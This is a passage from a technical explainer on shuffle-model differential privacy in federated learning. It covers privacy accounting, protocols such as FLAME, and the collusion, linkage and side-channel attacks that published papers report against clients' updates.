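Over 100 rounds with the closed formula's ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per round, and with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, simple addition gives a total ε of 21 and advanced composition gives 16. Even 16 is hardly a guarantee. With the ε of 0.035 per round calculated for yes/no answers, advanced composition gives about 2. A tighter bound for a single round can therefore make the difference between a meaningful guarantee for the whole run and almost none. The total δ also rises to about 10⁻⁴, the usual upper limit for 10,000 clients.

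Feldman and colleagues calculate a lower total privacy loss by using Rényi differential privacy, a variant of DP that tracks averages of the probability ratio. They convert the result into ε and δ only at the end, which avoids counting the worst case separately in every round.

Random sampling reduces the loss further. If each round uses m clients drawn at random from N, and the adversary does not know which ones, the guarantee for the round improves from ε to

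ε′ = log(1 + (m/N) · (e^ε − 1))

and δ shrinks by the factor m/N. Suppose the 10,000 clients are a fresh draw from a million phones in each round. The closed formula's 0.21 becomes 0.0024, and the total after 100 rounds falls from 16 to about 0.13. The reason is that any particular phone is absent from 99 per cent of the rounds, and the adversary cannot tell which.

The improvement disappears against a server that selects the clients itself, so some other party has to make the draw and keep it secret. The shuffler could do this, but clients would then have to trust it with one more task.

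Sampling records is easier to keep secret than sampling clients, because a client can choose its own records without telling anyone. In *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning* (2020), Girgis and colleagues combine shuffling with both kinds of sampling, so a random subset of clients takes part in a round and each uses a random subset of its records. Sampling records helps protect a single patient's record, which is usually absent from the round, but it does not hide the hospital's data as a whole, because the hospital still sends an update. It may be the only sampling gain available to hospitals that take part in every round. *Renyi Differential Privacy of the Subsampled Shuffle Model in Distributed Learning* (2021) later analyzes sampling and shuffling with Rényi accounting.

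### Why long updates are harder

An update may contain millions of numbers. A client can protect them by dividing its privacy budget, so that each of d numbers gets ε₀/d, but each number then needs much more noise. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7,850 parameters on 1,000 clients and gave each client a total local budget of 78.5, or 0.01 per parameter. Laplace noise at that level has a standard deviation of 141, on values between 0 and 1. Averaging over 1,000 clients reduces it to 4.5, which is still more than four times the range of the values. A local budget of 78.5 for the whole update also gives no protection in itself, because e^78.5 has 35 digits.

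The other option is to limit the list's overall length and add noise to the whole list, so that the noise need not cover the largest possible change in every parameter at once. The difficulty is in the proof. Takagi and Liew show that with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the blanket shrinks exponentially with √d. In many dimensions, the noise nearly always moves the update by about the same distance, σ₀√d, so the messages from each possible update mostly lie in a thin shell around it. The shells for all possible updates have almost no region in common, which leaves almost nothing that all clients' messages share.

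The upper bound on ε then becomes useless, while the lower bound does not change. The true privacy of shuffled high-dimensional updates could lie anywhere between them, and Takagi and Liew describe closing the gap as an open problem. A designer of a million-parameter model therefore cannot assume that the numbers for yes/no answers hold for updates with the same noise.

### An early attempt: FLAME

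FLAME was one of the first systems to face this problem. Liu and colleagues proposed three protocols, each meant to repair a weakness in the one before:

- **SS-Simple** divides the budget equally among all parameters and shuffles the results.
- **SS-Double** has each client pick k parameters at random and send only those. Each gets a larger share of the budget, and the random choice adds a sampling gain to the shuffling gain.
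- **SS-Topk** has each client send the k parameters with the largest changes, because a random choice discards most of the useful information.

SS-Double needs the dummy values described earlier because the proof for shuffling assumes a fixed number of messages, and random selection would make that number vary. In a simulation with 75,755 parameters, Liu and colleagues calculated that the shuffled level was 2.55 times lower than the local level for SS-Simple and 137 times lower for SS-Double.

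Clients in SS-Topk hide the positions of their largest changes from the shuffler by adding decoy positions that contain only noise. In the experiment with 7,850 parameters, each client had 157 real positions and reported sixteen times that number, including decoys. Before seeing a client's report, the shuffler would give any position a 2 per cent chance of being among that client's largest changes. Seeing the position in the report raised this to only 6.25 per cent.

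That experiment trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one epoch (one pass of training), Liu and colleagues report a shuffled level of 0.91 for SS-Simple and 0.24 for SS-Double and SS-Topk. SS-Double was 4.07 per cent more accurate than SS-Simple, and SS-Topk was 55.5 per cent more accurate than SS-Double. With a tenth of the parameters selected, SS-Topk came within 1.48 per cent of the accuracy of training without privacy protection, with a stated guarantee of ε = 2.348 and δ = 5 · 10⁻⁶ per epoch.

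This privacy guarantee is per epoch, and the model trained for two epochs. Adding them gives the whole run an ε of about 4.7 and a δ of 10⁻⁵. One client's data could then make an outcome 110 times as likely, compared with 10 times for a single epoch. MNIST needs very little training, but a larger model would normally need many more epochs, and twenty would bring ε to 47.

The guarantee also looks doubtful. Liu and colleagues count the full sampling gain for SS-Topk, but that gain depends on choosing parameters at random, without regard to the data. A client whose largest change is always in the same parameter will always report that parameter, so the server would know whether the client took part. By their own calculation, SS-Topk's 0.24 becomes 20.53 without the sampling gain.

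A second difficulty for all three protocols is that their proofs calculate the privacy of each parameter separately and add up the results, which is valid if each parameter is shuffled independently. But FLAME's shuffler permutes whole messages, each holding many of one client's values. Even if each value is too noisy to recognise, 157 values with a privacy budget of 0.5 each can together identify a particular client's data. FLAME showed that sending only the most important parameters can preserve accuracy under heavy noise, but its privacy figures are unsuitable as a benchmark.

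### Sending several messages per client

One remedy is for each client to send several messages that the shuffler mixes independently. In the simplest version, the client sends each parameter in its own message, labeled with the parameter's position. The server then receives 1,000 values for the first parameter and 1,000 for the second without knowing which belong together, so the privacy losses can validly be added up. The privacy budget still has to cover all the parameters, so this does not solve the noise problem.

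A more powerful version splits the values themselves, as in the protocol of Ishai and colleagues for adding private numbers. Suppose a client holds the value 7 and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. The client picks two random pieces, such as 412 and 803, and chooses 792 as the third so that the total, 2,007, leaves a remainder of 7. The shuffler mixes the pieces from all clients. The server adds them and takes the remainder, which is the correct sum as long as the true total is below 1,000. If each client sends enough pieces, the server can learn practically nothing else, because it would have to guess which pieces belong together.

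The noise now has to protect only the sum. If the sum needs noise with standard deviation σ, each of 10,000 clients can add independent noise with standard deviation σ/100 to its value before splitting it, and the clients' noise adds up to the required amount. With one message per client, each message must be noisy enough to hide its contents among the others, so the total noise is larger. Some of this increase is unavoidable. Feldman and colleagues point out that when the server counts how many clients hold each possible value, any protocol with a single message per client has an extra error on the order of 1/√n, as a fraction of the n clients.

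*Multi-Message Shuffled Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023), by Girgis and Diggavi, applies this approach to model training, where it is attractive because an update has many parameters and excess noise affects each one. The approach requires more communication, since every extra piece adds traffic, and a more demanding shuffler. Takagi and Liew restrict their work to single messages for this reason. The shuffler has to hide which messages came from the same client, including any hint from their timing or grouping, whereas with single messages it only has to remove the names.

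Splitting also gives up the protection clients would otherwise have if the shuffler failed. A single noisy message would keep its local privacy level ε₀, but a server that learns which pieces came from one client can add them up and recover that client's value with only a hundredth of the intended noise.

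## What is lost if the shuffler or other clients collude with the server?

If the shuffler tells the server which client sent each update, each client is protected only by the noise it added itself. A client that added enough noise for a local privacy level ε₀ still has that guarantee, but if a client added none, the server can read its exact update and knows who sent it.

In the yes/no example with 10,000 clients and ε₀ = 1, this collusion raises ε from about 0.035 to 1. A server that considered both answers equally likely beforehand can guess a client's true answer correctly 73 per cent of the time. The client loses a lot of privacy but can still plausibly deny its answer.

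Many designs would leave clients with less protection, because shuffling appeals by letting them add less noise. The table uses the closed formula to show which local privacy levels give a shuffled level of about 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Clients | Local level ε₀ | Shuffled level ε | Chance that a client's yes/no answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.57 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0.53 | 98.2% |
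| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.49 | 99.75% |

The four designs are about equally private if the shuffler is honest, but if it is dishonest, the million clients have almost no protection, because each gives a false answer only about once in 400. A designer who doubts the shuffler should therefore choose an ε₀ that gives acceptable privacy without shuffling, and treat any gain from shuffling as extra. That privacy must hold over the whole training run, because local privacy losses also add up. Twenty rounds at ε₀ = 2 give a total of 40, which is too high to protect anyone.

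Clients lose different amounts of privacy if they choose their own local levels, as in the scheme of Riya and colleagues. A client that chose a level of 1 would keep a modest guarantee, while one that chose 8 would keep practically none, because e⁸ is nearly 3,000.

### When each client adds only a share of the noise

Clients that send several messages each may have no ε₀ guarantee left if collusion removes the protection from shuffling, because their randomisers need not satisfy local DP, as *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2023) notes.

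Athanasiou, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2025), in *Enhancing Metric Privacy With a Shuffler*, compared how much privacy different kinds of noise still provide when an adversary controls the shuffler. They use metric privacy, a variant of DP in which the limit e^ε becomes e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between two possible values. Nearby values must look alike to the adversary, while distant ones may be easier to tell apart. For example, a location service might learn which district someone is in but not their address.

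Geo-Shuffle and SGDL-Shuffle both add up whole numbers. In Geo-Shuffle, each client adds the full amount of geometric noise, the whole-number counterpart of Laplace noise. In SGDL-Shuffle, each of n clients adds a 1/n share, so the total noise is what a trusted party would have added once. Both mechanisms encode each client's noisy number as a string of bits, and the shuffler mixes the bits from all clients, so the server learns only the total.

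Sharing the noise makes the result much more accurate. In a test that located the centre of 1,000 addresses in Austin, Texas, the typical error was 2 metres with SGDL-Shuffle, 40 metres with Geo-Shuffle and 300 metres without a shuffler, all at the same privacy level. But with 150 clients and equal shuffled privacy levels, a compromised shuffler leaves a local privacy level of about 1 in Geo-Shuffle and about 5 in SGDL-Shuffle. The largest probability ratio for two neighbouring values is then 2.7 in Geo-Shuffle and 148 in SGDL-Shuffle.

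The difference arises because a 1/n share of the noise is usually zero. With 150 clients and a shuffled level of 0.1, about 97 per cent of the clients in SGDL-Shuffle add no noise. A client that holds 500 is therefore about 165 times as likely to report 500 as a client that holds 501. With more clients, the shares are even smaller. Athanasiou and colleagues suggest accepting the larger error of Geo-Shuffle wherever someone might compromise the shuffler. They tested sums of single numbers, not model training, but the same weakness affects any protocol that relies on very small shares of noise.

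### When other clients collude

If the shuffler is honest but some clients tell the server what they sent, the remaining clients are hidden only among one another, as in the example of the three hospitals. The colluders could be dishonest people, phones that an attacker has taken over, or fake accounts that the server's operator created.

If some clients collude with the server, the amplification bound still applies, but n counts only the honest clients. For 10,000 clients at ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the closed formula gives ε = 0.21 if everyone is honest, 0.29 if half the clients collude, and 0.57 if 90 per cent collude, leaving 1,000 honest clients. With fewer than 632 honest clients, the theorem's condition fails and the only certain guarantee is ε₀ = 1. For yes/no answers, calculating ε directly gives smaller values, 0.035 if everyone is honest and about 0.12 if 90 per cent collude.

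The usual definition of shuffle privacy assumes that all clients follow the protocol. *Connecting Robust Shuffle Privacy and Pan-Privacy* (Balcer, Cheu and colleagues, 2020) defines a protocol as (ε, δ, γ)-robustly shuffle private if the shuffled messages satisfy (ε, δ)-DP whenever at least a fraction γ of the n clients follow the protocol. The protocol in the example is therefore (0.57, 10⁻⁶, 0.1)-robust.

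This definition considers only the honest clients' messages, as if the malicious clients had sent nothing. *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation* (2020) explains that this is enough because dropping out is the worst that malicious clients can do to the others' privacy. If the honest messages are already private, the server could add any other messages itself, and processing a private result cannot make it less private. The argument does not cover accuracy, which fabricated messages can ruin.

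According to *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022), many published shuffle protocols are already robust, but some are not. In an extreme case, one client would add the noise for everyone and could remove all the protection by leaving. When clients share the noise equally, the protection weakens gradually. If 9,000 of 10,000 clients reveal their shares, the remaining noise has about a third of its intended standard deviation.

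### How much do 10 per cent of clients matter?

Recent papers report much larger increases in ε. Murakami and colleagues write that, with a million clients and δ = 10⁻¹², ε can rise from 1.1 to 8.3 if 10 per cent of the clients collude with the server. They use this to argue that ordinary shuffling is unsafe.

Losing 100,000 of a million clients to collusion does not in itself weaken privacy that much. At ε₀ = 8.2, it raises ε only from 1.04 to 1.08. At ε₀ = 8.3, the guarantee reverts to ε₀ because the formula applies only up to an ε₀ of about 8.39 for a million clients and 8.29 for 900,000. This jump comes from the limits of the proof and does not mean that the server suddenly learns far more.

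The starting figure of 1.1 also needs checking, because the formula uses the higher clone probability from the 2023 follow-up to the clone paper, and that probability is valid only for some randomisers. The original general theorem does not apply at ε₀ = 8.3, even if all million clients are honest.

*Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, a later paper by the same three researchers, gives similar figures from *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (2025). With 600,000 clients, again with 10 per cent colluding, ε rises from 1 to 7.2 in protocols that use local DP and from 4 to 20 in another protocol. A failed condition probably explains the rise to 7.2 as well, because the original theorem allows an ε₀ of at most 7.19 for 600,000 clients and 7.08 for the 540,000 who do not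 collude.

Even so, a few colluders can void the formal guarantee of a system that operates close to the limit. Calculating ε₀ for the number of clients who are almost certainly honest prevents this, but nobody knows that number exactly. The June 2026 paper cites estimates that 11 to 20 per cent of accounts on X are fake, rising to 43 per cent during elections. Planning for 50 per cent is safer but can quadruple the squared error of the results.

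### Letting the shuffler add the noise

Colluding clients weaken the others' protection because they can reveal how much noise they added themselves. The local-noise-free protocol in *Augmented Shuffle Protocols* gives the job to the shuffler. It counts how many clients hold each value on a fixed list:

1. Each client encrypts its true value with the server's public key and sends it to the shuffler.
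2. The shuffler keeps each message with probability β and discards the rest.
3. For every value on the list, the shuffler draws a random number and adds that many encrypted dummies.
4. The shuffler permutes all the messages and forwards them.
5. The server decrypts and counts them, subtracts the average number of dummies and corrects for the discarded messages.

Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 clients collude with the server to learn the last client's yes/no answer. They can subtract their own messages but not the dummies. If the number of "yes" messages left is one more than the average number of dummies, the extra "yes" could be the last client's answer or another dummy. The privacy proof therefore needs to consider only one client. If that client's value plus the dummies satisfies (ε/2, δ/2)-DP, the whole protocol satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, however many other clients collude. The parameters double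 because changing one client's answer lowers one count and raises another.

The protocol needs few dummies when the list of possible values is short. With β = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², one version adds 108 dummies per value on average, or 216 for a yes/no question. For a list of a billion values, Murakami and colleagues estimate a running time of about three years. Their own protocol reduces this to a day by filtering out unpopular values first. Neither protocol is well suited to model updates, because a long row of continuous parameters has too many possible values to list.

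The method also requires more trust in the shuffler, which must draw the numbers of dummies at random and keep them secret. In the yes/no case, it could cancel all the noise by telling the server two numbers, without revealing the permutation. If it does reveal the permutation, the clients have added no noise of their own to protect their data. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols* claims DP if either the server or the shuffler is corrupt, but not if they collude.

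An intermediate design, the uniform-dummies protocol, keeps the clients' noise and has the shuffler add random dummies. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* reports that ε still rises slightly when clients collude with the server, though far less than with ordinary shuffling. Clients also keep their ε₀ guarantee if the shuffler colludes with the server. This design is probably the better compromise where both kinds of collusion are plausible.

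### Emptying or filling the batch

An adversary without colluders can create the same situation with a trickle attack, which holds back every message in the batch except the target's, or a flooding attack, which fills the rest of the batch with the adversary's own messages. In both cases, the target is protected only by its local guarantee, ε₀. A partial attack also weakens privacy. Holding back 9,000 of the 10,000 messages raises the bound to 0.57, the same as when 9,000 clients collude.

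Trickle and flooding attacks need different defences. A minimum batch size exposes a crude trickle attack, and guaranteed delivery prevents the shuffler from mounting one. Neither stops flooding, because a batch of one honest message and 9,999 fakes meets the minimum size and may contain every message sent. Damie and colleagues recommend authentication to prevent one malicious participant from filling a batch alone. Some shufflers, including mix networks, need anonymous authentication, in which a client proves that it is allowed to take part without revealing its identity.

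Flooding the batch with fake clients is a greater danger in cross-device training, where the operator cannot know the owners of millions of phones. A group of ten hospitals would notice nine unknown new members. The hospitals are much more exposed to collusion among real members, since a few of them can make up most of the batch.

### Comparing rounds

An intersection attack narrows down who sent a set of linked messages by checking which phones were present in every round where those messages appeared. Suppose each of 10,000 phones has a one-in-ten chance of joining each round, and an adversary has recognised messages from the same unknown sender in four rounds. About 1,000 phones were present in the first of these rounds, 100 in both of the first two, and ten in all of the first three. On average, only one phone besides the sender was present in all four.

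This attack works only if the adversary can link messages, which depends on what they contain. Damie and colleagues note that it fails against the protocol of Ishai and colleagues, where each message is a random-looking piece of a number. They also describe a defence, Buddies, that aims to keep the set of possible senders large throughout a series of messages, but they found no results on how well it scales for private computations. Hospitals that take part in every round are safe from this attack because their attendance records are identical.

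Mix networks face a related danger, the replay attack, in which a malicious server in the chain copies one client's encrypted message and sends it again in a later round. The server can then identify that client's message because it appears in both outputs. With noisy updates, an exact repeat would be easy to spot, because fresh noise would almost never produce the same long list of numbers twice. Anonymous authentication can also help against replays.

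### What network traffic gives away

An observer who can watch the whole network, such as a state agency, may be able to trace messages through a mix network without breaking any encryption. Damie and colleagues suggest increasing the traffic and placing the servers in several countries, so that one observer is less likely to see them all. They consider the other kinds of shuffler secure against this attack by design.

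An observer can weaken a client's privacy even without tracing any messages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Attacks and New Principles in the Shuffle Model of Differential Privacy*, assumed a perfect shuffle and unbroken encryption. Their adversary sees the shuffled output and up to three facts about a client's traffic: which rounds the client joined, how many messages it sent and how long they were. An eavesdropper on a wireless network can often learn these facts, and the shuffler sees them directly. Wang and colleagues calculated how much privacy several published protocols would lose to this adversary.

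In one training example, 1,000 of 60,000 clients take part in each round, and each sends one randomly chosen parameter of its update with a local privacy level of 2. If nobody knows who took part, the privacy loss from one round is at most ε = 0.0064 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the adversary knows that a client took part, the loss is at least 0.27, more than 41 times as much. Shuffling still hides the client among the 1,000 in its round, but the added privacy from random sampling is gone. Federated learning is especially exposed because a phone that takes part must first download the model, which produces a conspicuous burst of traffic.

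Timing can also remove the privacy gain from shuffling completely. In some theoretical models, the shuffler picks one client at a time to answer each question, so anyone who sees when a client sends its message knows which answer is its own. The client is then protected only by its local privacy level. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with 10,000 clients, a local level of 2.81 is enough to reach a shuffled level of 0.2. At that local level, each client sends its true yes/no answer 94.3 per cent of the time.

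The number of messages a client sends can be just as revealing. In one protocol for adding up zeros and ones, a client that holds a one sends it as a message, while a client that holds a zero does not. Both may add a few random messages as noise. With 10,000 clients, each adds so little noise that the number of messages it sends equals its value at least 95 per cent of the time. The privacy loss is infinite because a client that sends no messages must hold a zero.

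Having clients that hold a zero send an empty message would not fix the problem. The server could count the empty messages and learn exactly how many clients hold a zero, so the loss would still be infinite. Wang and colleagues instead propose that all clients add one to their values, so that they all have something to send, and that the server subtract the number of clients from the total. This works only in protocols that accept values above one.

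Message length can weaken the anonymity that shuffling provides when clients report different kinds of data or compress their updates. In a protocol for tracking a value over time, clients choose at random how detailed a report to send, and more detailed reports are longer. With 1,024 time steps, there are 11 levels of detail, so knowing a message's length shrinks the crowd its sender hides in from 10,000 to about 900. Clients can prevent this by padding every message to the maximum length. Athanasiou and colleagues build a similar precaution into their mechanisms by having every client send the same number of bits whatever its value.

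Hiding which round a client takes part in requires more messages. Clients can answer independent questions all in the same period, so nobody can see which question a client chose. But training rounds must run in sequence, because each starts from the model the last one produced. Wang and colleagues therefore have each client secretly choose one round for its real update and send an encrypted dummy in every other round. This also removes the need to trust the shuffler with the sampling, but over 60 rounds each client sends 60 messages instead of one.

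A version that requires fewer messages divides the rounds into groups, and each client sends messages during only one group. With six groups of ten rounds, a client sends ten messages and is hidden among everyone who chose the same group, about 10,000 of the 60,000 clients if they spread out evenly.

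## Can the server tell from the updates who sent them?

Suppose the shuffler is honest, keeps the permutation secret and colludes with nobody. If the shuffler permutes whole updates, the server still receives each one intact, and its contents depend on the sender's data. A children's hospital and a heart clinic, for example, will send different updates in every round, and a server that keeps them all may learn to recognise each sender.

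Linkage means working out that updates from different rounds came from the same client. A server could link 50 updates from 50 rounds to one hospital without knowing which hospital it is. To name the hospital, the server needs outside information, such as the records of a few patients it knows went there. Linkage makes naming more damaging, because identifying the sender of any one of the 50 updates identifies the sender of them all. It also does harm without a name, because the server can combine details from different rounds. Xu and colleagues mention a user name, a home address and a phone number that appear in different batches of text.

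### Why a client's updates resemble one another

In the three-hospital example, the difference between the model's score and the doctors' score sets an update's length, while the patient's test results set its direction. Hospital A's update of (8, 6, 2) points in the direction (4, 3, 1), and hospital C's update of (12, 4, 2) points in the direction (6, 2, 1).

Suppose that in the next round A trains on a new patient with test results of 5 and 4, C trains on one with results of 7 and 2, and the model again scores both too high. The server can compare the new updates with the old ones by cosine similarity:

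cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Hospital A's old update has a similarity of 0.999 with A's new one and 0.93 with hospital C's. C's old update has a similarity of 0.999 with C's new one and 0.94 with A's. The server can correctly match each hospital's old update to its new one, although neither hospital used the same patient twice.

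The same thing happens in large networks, because a linear layer's gradients depend directly on its inputs. In a language model, these inputs are internal representations of the text, which vary with its topic and style, so a client whose texts are always about ice hockey tends to send similar gradients in every round. Orekondy, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning*, had already found that updates reflect subtle differences in how users capture and generate data.

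### Matching updates between rounds

Xu and colleagues gave the first demonstration against a shuffler in 2023. Their server is semi-honest and links updates in four steps:

1. It takes the gradients of the linear layers from each update, joins them into one long list and scales the list to length 1.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every update from one round and every update from the next.
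3. It finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
4. It repeats this for each pair of neighbouring rounds and joins the matches into chains, one for each client.

The server compares neighbouring rounds because a gradient depends on the current model as well as on the data, and the model changes least from one round to the next. It needs to store only two rounds of updates at a time, and only one layer of the network from each update.

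Xu and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 for ten rounds. In the first test, each of 20 clients held newsgroup posts on a single topic. They scored the attack by purity, the share of updates that come from the most common client in their group. The attack grouped every update correctly, for a purity of 1.000, while random grouping gave 0.206. General clustering methods, which do not require a one-to-one match, reached at most 0.245.

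In the second test, each client was one speaker in a collection of conversations. With 70 speakers, the attack reached a purity of 0.497, compared with 0.148 for random grouping. With only three speakers, it reached 0.500, barely above the 0.458 that random grouping gives with so few speakers. Clients that each have a single topic are unusually easy to tell apart, and the speakers are probably closer to the clients a server would have in practice.

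The perfect result also depended on a server learning rate of one millionth, at which the model hardly changes between rounds. At a rate 100 times higher, purity for the newsgroup clients fell to 0.53. Xu and colleagues point out that training often ends with a very low learning rate, so the danger may be greatest in the last rounds. One-to-one matching also assumes that the same clients take part in every round, which is normal for hospitals but not for phones.

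### How much noise stops the matching?

Xu and colleagues then had each client limit every training example's gradient to a maximum length C, average the gradients and add Gaussian noise in proportion to C. For the newsgroup clients with C = 50, purity fell to 0.685 at ε = 10.87 and to 0.220 at ε = 2.2, which is close to random. At these two noise levels, the model took about three times as many iterations to converge, and each epoch took four times as long.

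The results for 20 speakers are less reassuring. Without any limit or noise, purity was 0.500. The table shows purity for different limits and privacy levels, all at δ = 10⁻⁴.

| Limit C | No noise | ε = 12.67 | ε = 3.10 | ε = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.295 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| 200 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.295 |

Limiting the gradients without adding noise made linkage much easier. A likely reason is that a few unusual sentences no longer dominate the average, so a speaker's typical style shows more clearly. Limiting gradients but adding too little noise could therefore make clients easier to recognise than doing neither.

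At ε = 12.67, purity was 1.000 with a clipping limit C of 50 and 0.250 with a limit of 200. For the same ε, the noise grows in proportion to C, but linkage depends on how large the noise is compared with the actual gradients. If most gradients are much shorter than C, the noise hides them. A client therefore can't judge from ε alone how easy its updates are to link.

### Naming the client behind an update

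In a source inference attack, the server knows that a record is in the training data and tries to find out which client holds it. Without a shuffler, the server tests every client's local model on the record. The client whose model has the smallest error probably holds the record. If clients send only changes to the model, the server can reconstruct each local model by adding that client's changes to the model it sent out.

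The server can still find the shuffled model that best fits the record, but it does not know which client sent it. Athanasiou and colleagues link a model to the target client using a shadow dataset, a small sample that resembles the client's data but contains none of its training records. For example, a pharmaceutical company that runs the server might know some of the patients a hospital has treated. The server tests all the shuffled models on the shadow dataset and assumes that the most accurate one belongs to the target.

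They tested this with ten clients on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. The images were split very unevenly, so each client had many from some categories and few from others. The shadow dataset was 5 per cent as large as the target's training data, and the clients added no noise. With a shuffler, source inference succeeded about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent without one and 10 per cent for guessing, so permuting whole updates gave practically no protection. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, the rate was 45 per cent with a shuffler and 52 per cent without one.

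These figures are for the round in which the attack worked best, and a real server would not know which round that was. The attack also works less well with a poorer sample. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell to 21 per cent when the shadow dataset was a tenth as large, and to 18 per cent when its colours were badly distorted, though both rates are still better than guessing.

More clients make the attack harder if they all take part. Without a shuffler, the success rate of source inference on CIFAR-100 fell from 77 per cent with ten clients to 26 per cent with 50. It rose above 70 per cent when only ten of the 50 took part in each round. Randomly sampling clients can improve the formal privacy level, but it leaves the server with fewer updates to tell apart.

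### A server that tampers with the model

A malicious server can make the owner of a record easier to identify. In the attack from *Where Does This Data Come From?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the server creates altered copies of the record, for example by rotating or cropping an image. After averaging the clients' updates, it changes the model to increase the error on the record and its copies, then sends the model to every client. The owner trains on the record again, which reverses much of the increase, while the other clients have no data that would do so. The server picks the client whose model has the lowest average error on the record and its copies.

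With ten clients, very unevenly divided shopping records and no shuffler or noise, this attack succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 66.2 per cent for a server that only observed the updates. For handwritten digits, the rates were 63.7 and 42.3 per cent. Much of the gain does not require tampering. A semi-honest server could also test the models on altered copies, which alone raised the rate for digits to 60.1 per cent.

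Clients would struggle to notice the attack. On one artificial dataset, it lowered the model's accuracy from 91.65 to 88.51 per cent. A milder version kept accuracy at 90.87 per cent and still identified the right client 61.4 per cent of the time, about ten percentage points more often than a server that only watched.

The attack can work even if all clients hold similar data. On an evenly divided CIFAR-10, it succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time when clients trained on their images ten times per round, but only 19.5 per cent when they trained on them once. Repeated training makes each local model memorise its client's images. Shuffling should help in this case. The server could still find the update that had memorised the record, but a shadow dataset would fit all ten clients about equally well, so the server could not use it to identify the sender. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Athanasiou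 and colleagues tested this combination.

### When each client chooses its own noise

Noise hides the resemblance between a client's updates, but a server that knows how much noise a client added can remove some of that noise. Riya and colleagues tested this over 50 rounds, with 20 of 200 clients taking part in each round. Each client had a local privacy level between 0.5 and 8 per round. Every update arrives with its privacy level attached because the server gives less noisy updates more weight.

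The server generates artificial pairs of clean and noisy gradients and trains a neural network to recover the clean gradient from the noisy one and its privacy level. It then denoises the real updates with this network and matches them by cosine similarity with updates from nearby rounds. Denoising raised the average similarity between an update and the client's true gradient from 0.12 to 0.45, and linkage accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.76. The denoised gradients were still inaccurate, but they kept enough of each client's pattern to distinguish that client from the others.

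The server also used the denoised updates for the inferences about household habits mentioned earlier. Ordinary shuffling lowered its accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.69. Clients that had chosen weak privacy were the most exposed:

| Local privacy level | Accuracy without shuffling | Accuracy with ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Above 1 and up to 4 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Above 4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

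It is surprising that shuffling lowered these figures, because permuting whole updates does not change their contents. The server may have known each update's noise less exactly in the shuffled version. Shuffling cannot be expected to prevent this kind of inference, only to make it harder to tell which household the result applies to.

The privacy level attached to each update weakens even that protection. If the five levels are equally common, only about four of the 20 updates in a round have any given level. When a client always chooses the same level, the server only has to look for its update among those four.

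Linkage, like the other attacks, depends heavily on how different the clients' data are. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Riya and colleagues found that linkage was no better than chance when every client held a similar mixture of images. When the mixtures were uneven, linkage accuracy was 0.42 without a shuffler and 0.31 with one.

### How can the attacks succeed if the theorem is correct?

The amplification theorem limits what the server can learn about a client's data. A related theorem limits how often it can pick out a client's message. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, consider a server that knows exactly how likely each client is to send any possible message. In the simplest case, all clients except the target behave alike. For each message yᵢ in the batch, the server computes rᵢ, the probability that the target would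 send it divided by the probability that another client would. The probability that message g came from the target is then

r_g / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

The server's best strategy is to choose the message with the largest ratio. Local DP limits each ratio to at most e^(ε₀), and with many clients the ratios add up to about n. Su and colleagues prove that the server's chance of success is at most e^(ε₀)/n, even if the other clients all behave differently.

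The yes/no example shows where this number comes from. Suppose that, of 10,000 clients with ε₀ = 1, only the target's true answer is yes. Because of the random lies, the server receives about 2,700 yeses. The target's answer is among them with probability 0.73, and the server has to pick one of them at random. It finds the target's answer about once in 3,700 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if it had no information.

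The bound applies to linkage too. An earlier update can help the server only by revealing information about the sender's data, which the theorem already assumes the server knows. If the clients add fresh noise in every round, the chance of finding the same client's next update is therefore at most e^(ε₀)/n. The table shows this limit, with a dash where it exceeds 100 per cent.

| Clients in the round | ε₀ = 1 | ε₀ = 2 | ε₀ = 4 | ε₀ = 8 |
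|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 74% | – | – |
| 20 | 14% | 37% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% | – |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 30% |

This table doesn't cover most of the successful attacks, because the clients added no noise. These include the attacks by Athanasiou and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and the perfect match for the newsgroup clients. Without noise, ε₀ is infinite, so neither theorem gives a privacy guarantee, however many clients take part.

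The clients in Riya and colleagues' study did add noise, but many added little and the groups were small. For a client in a group of four, the theorem limits linkage accuracy to 68 per cent at ε₀ = 1, and the limit reaches 100 per cent at about ε₀ = 1.4. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Gaussian noise has no finite ε₀ without a δ, but they show that a linkage accuracy of 0.76 is no reason to doubt the theorem.

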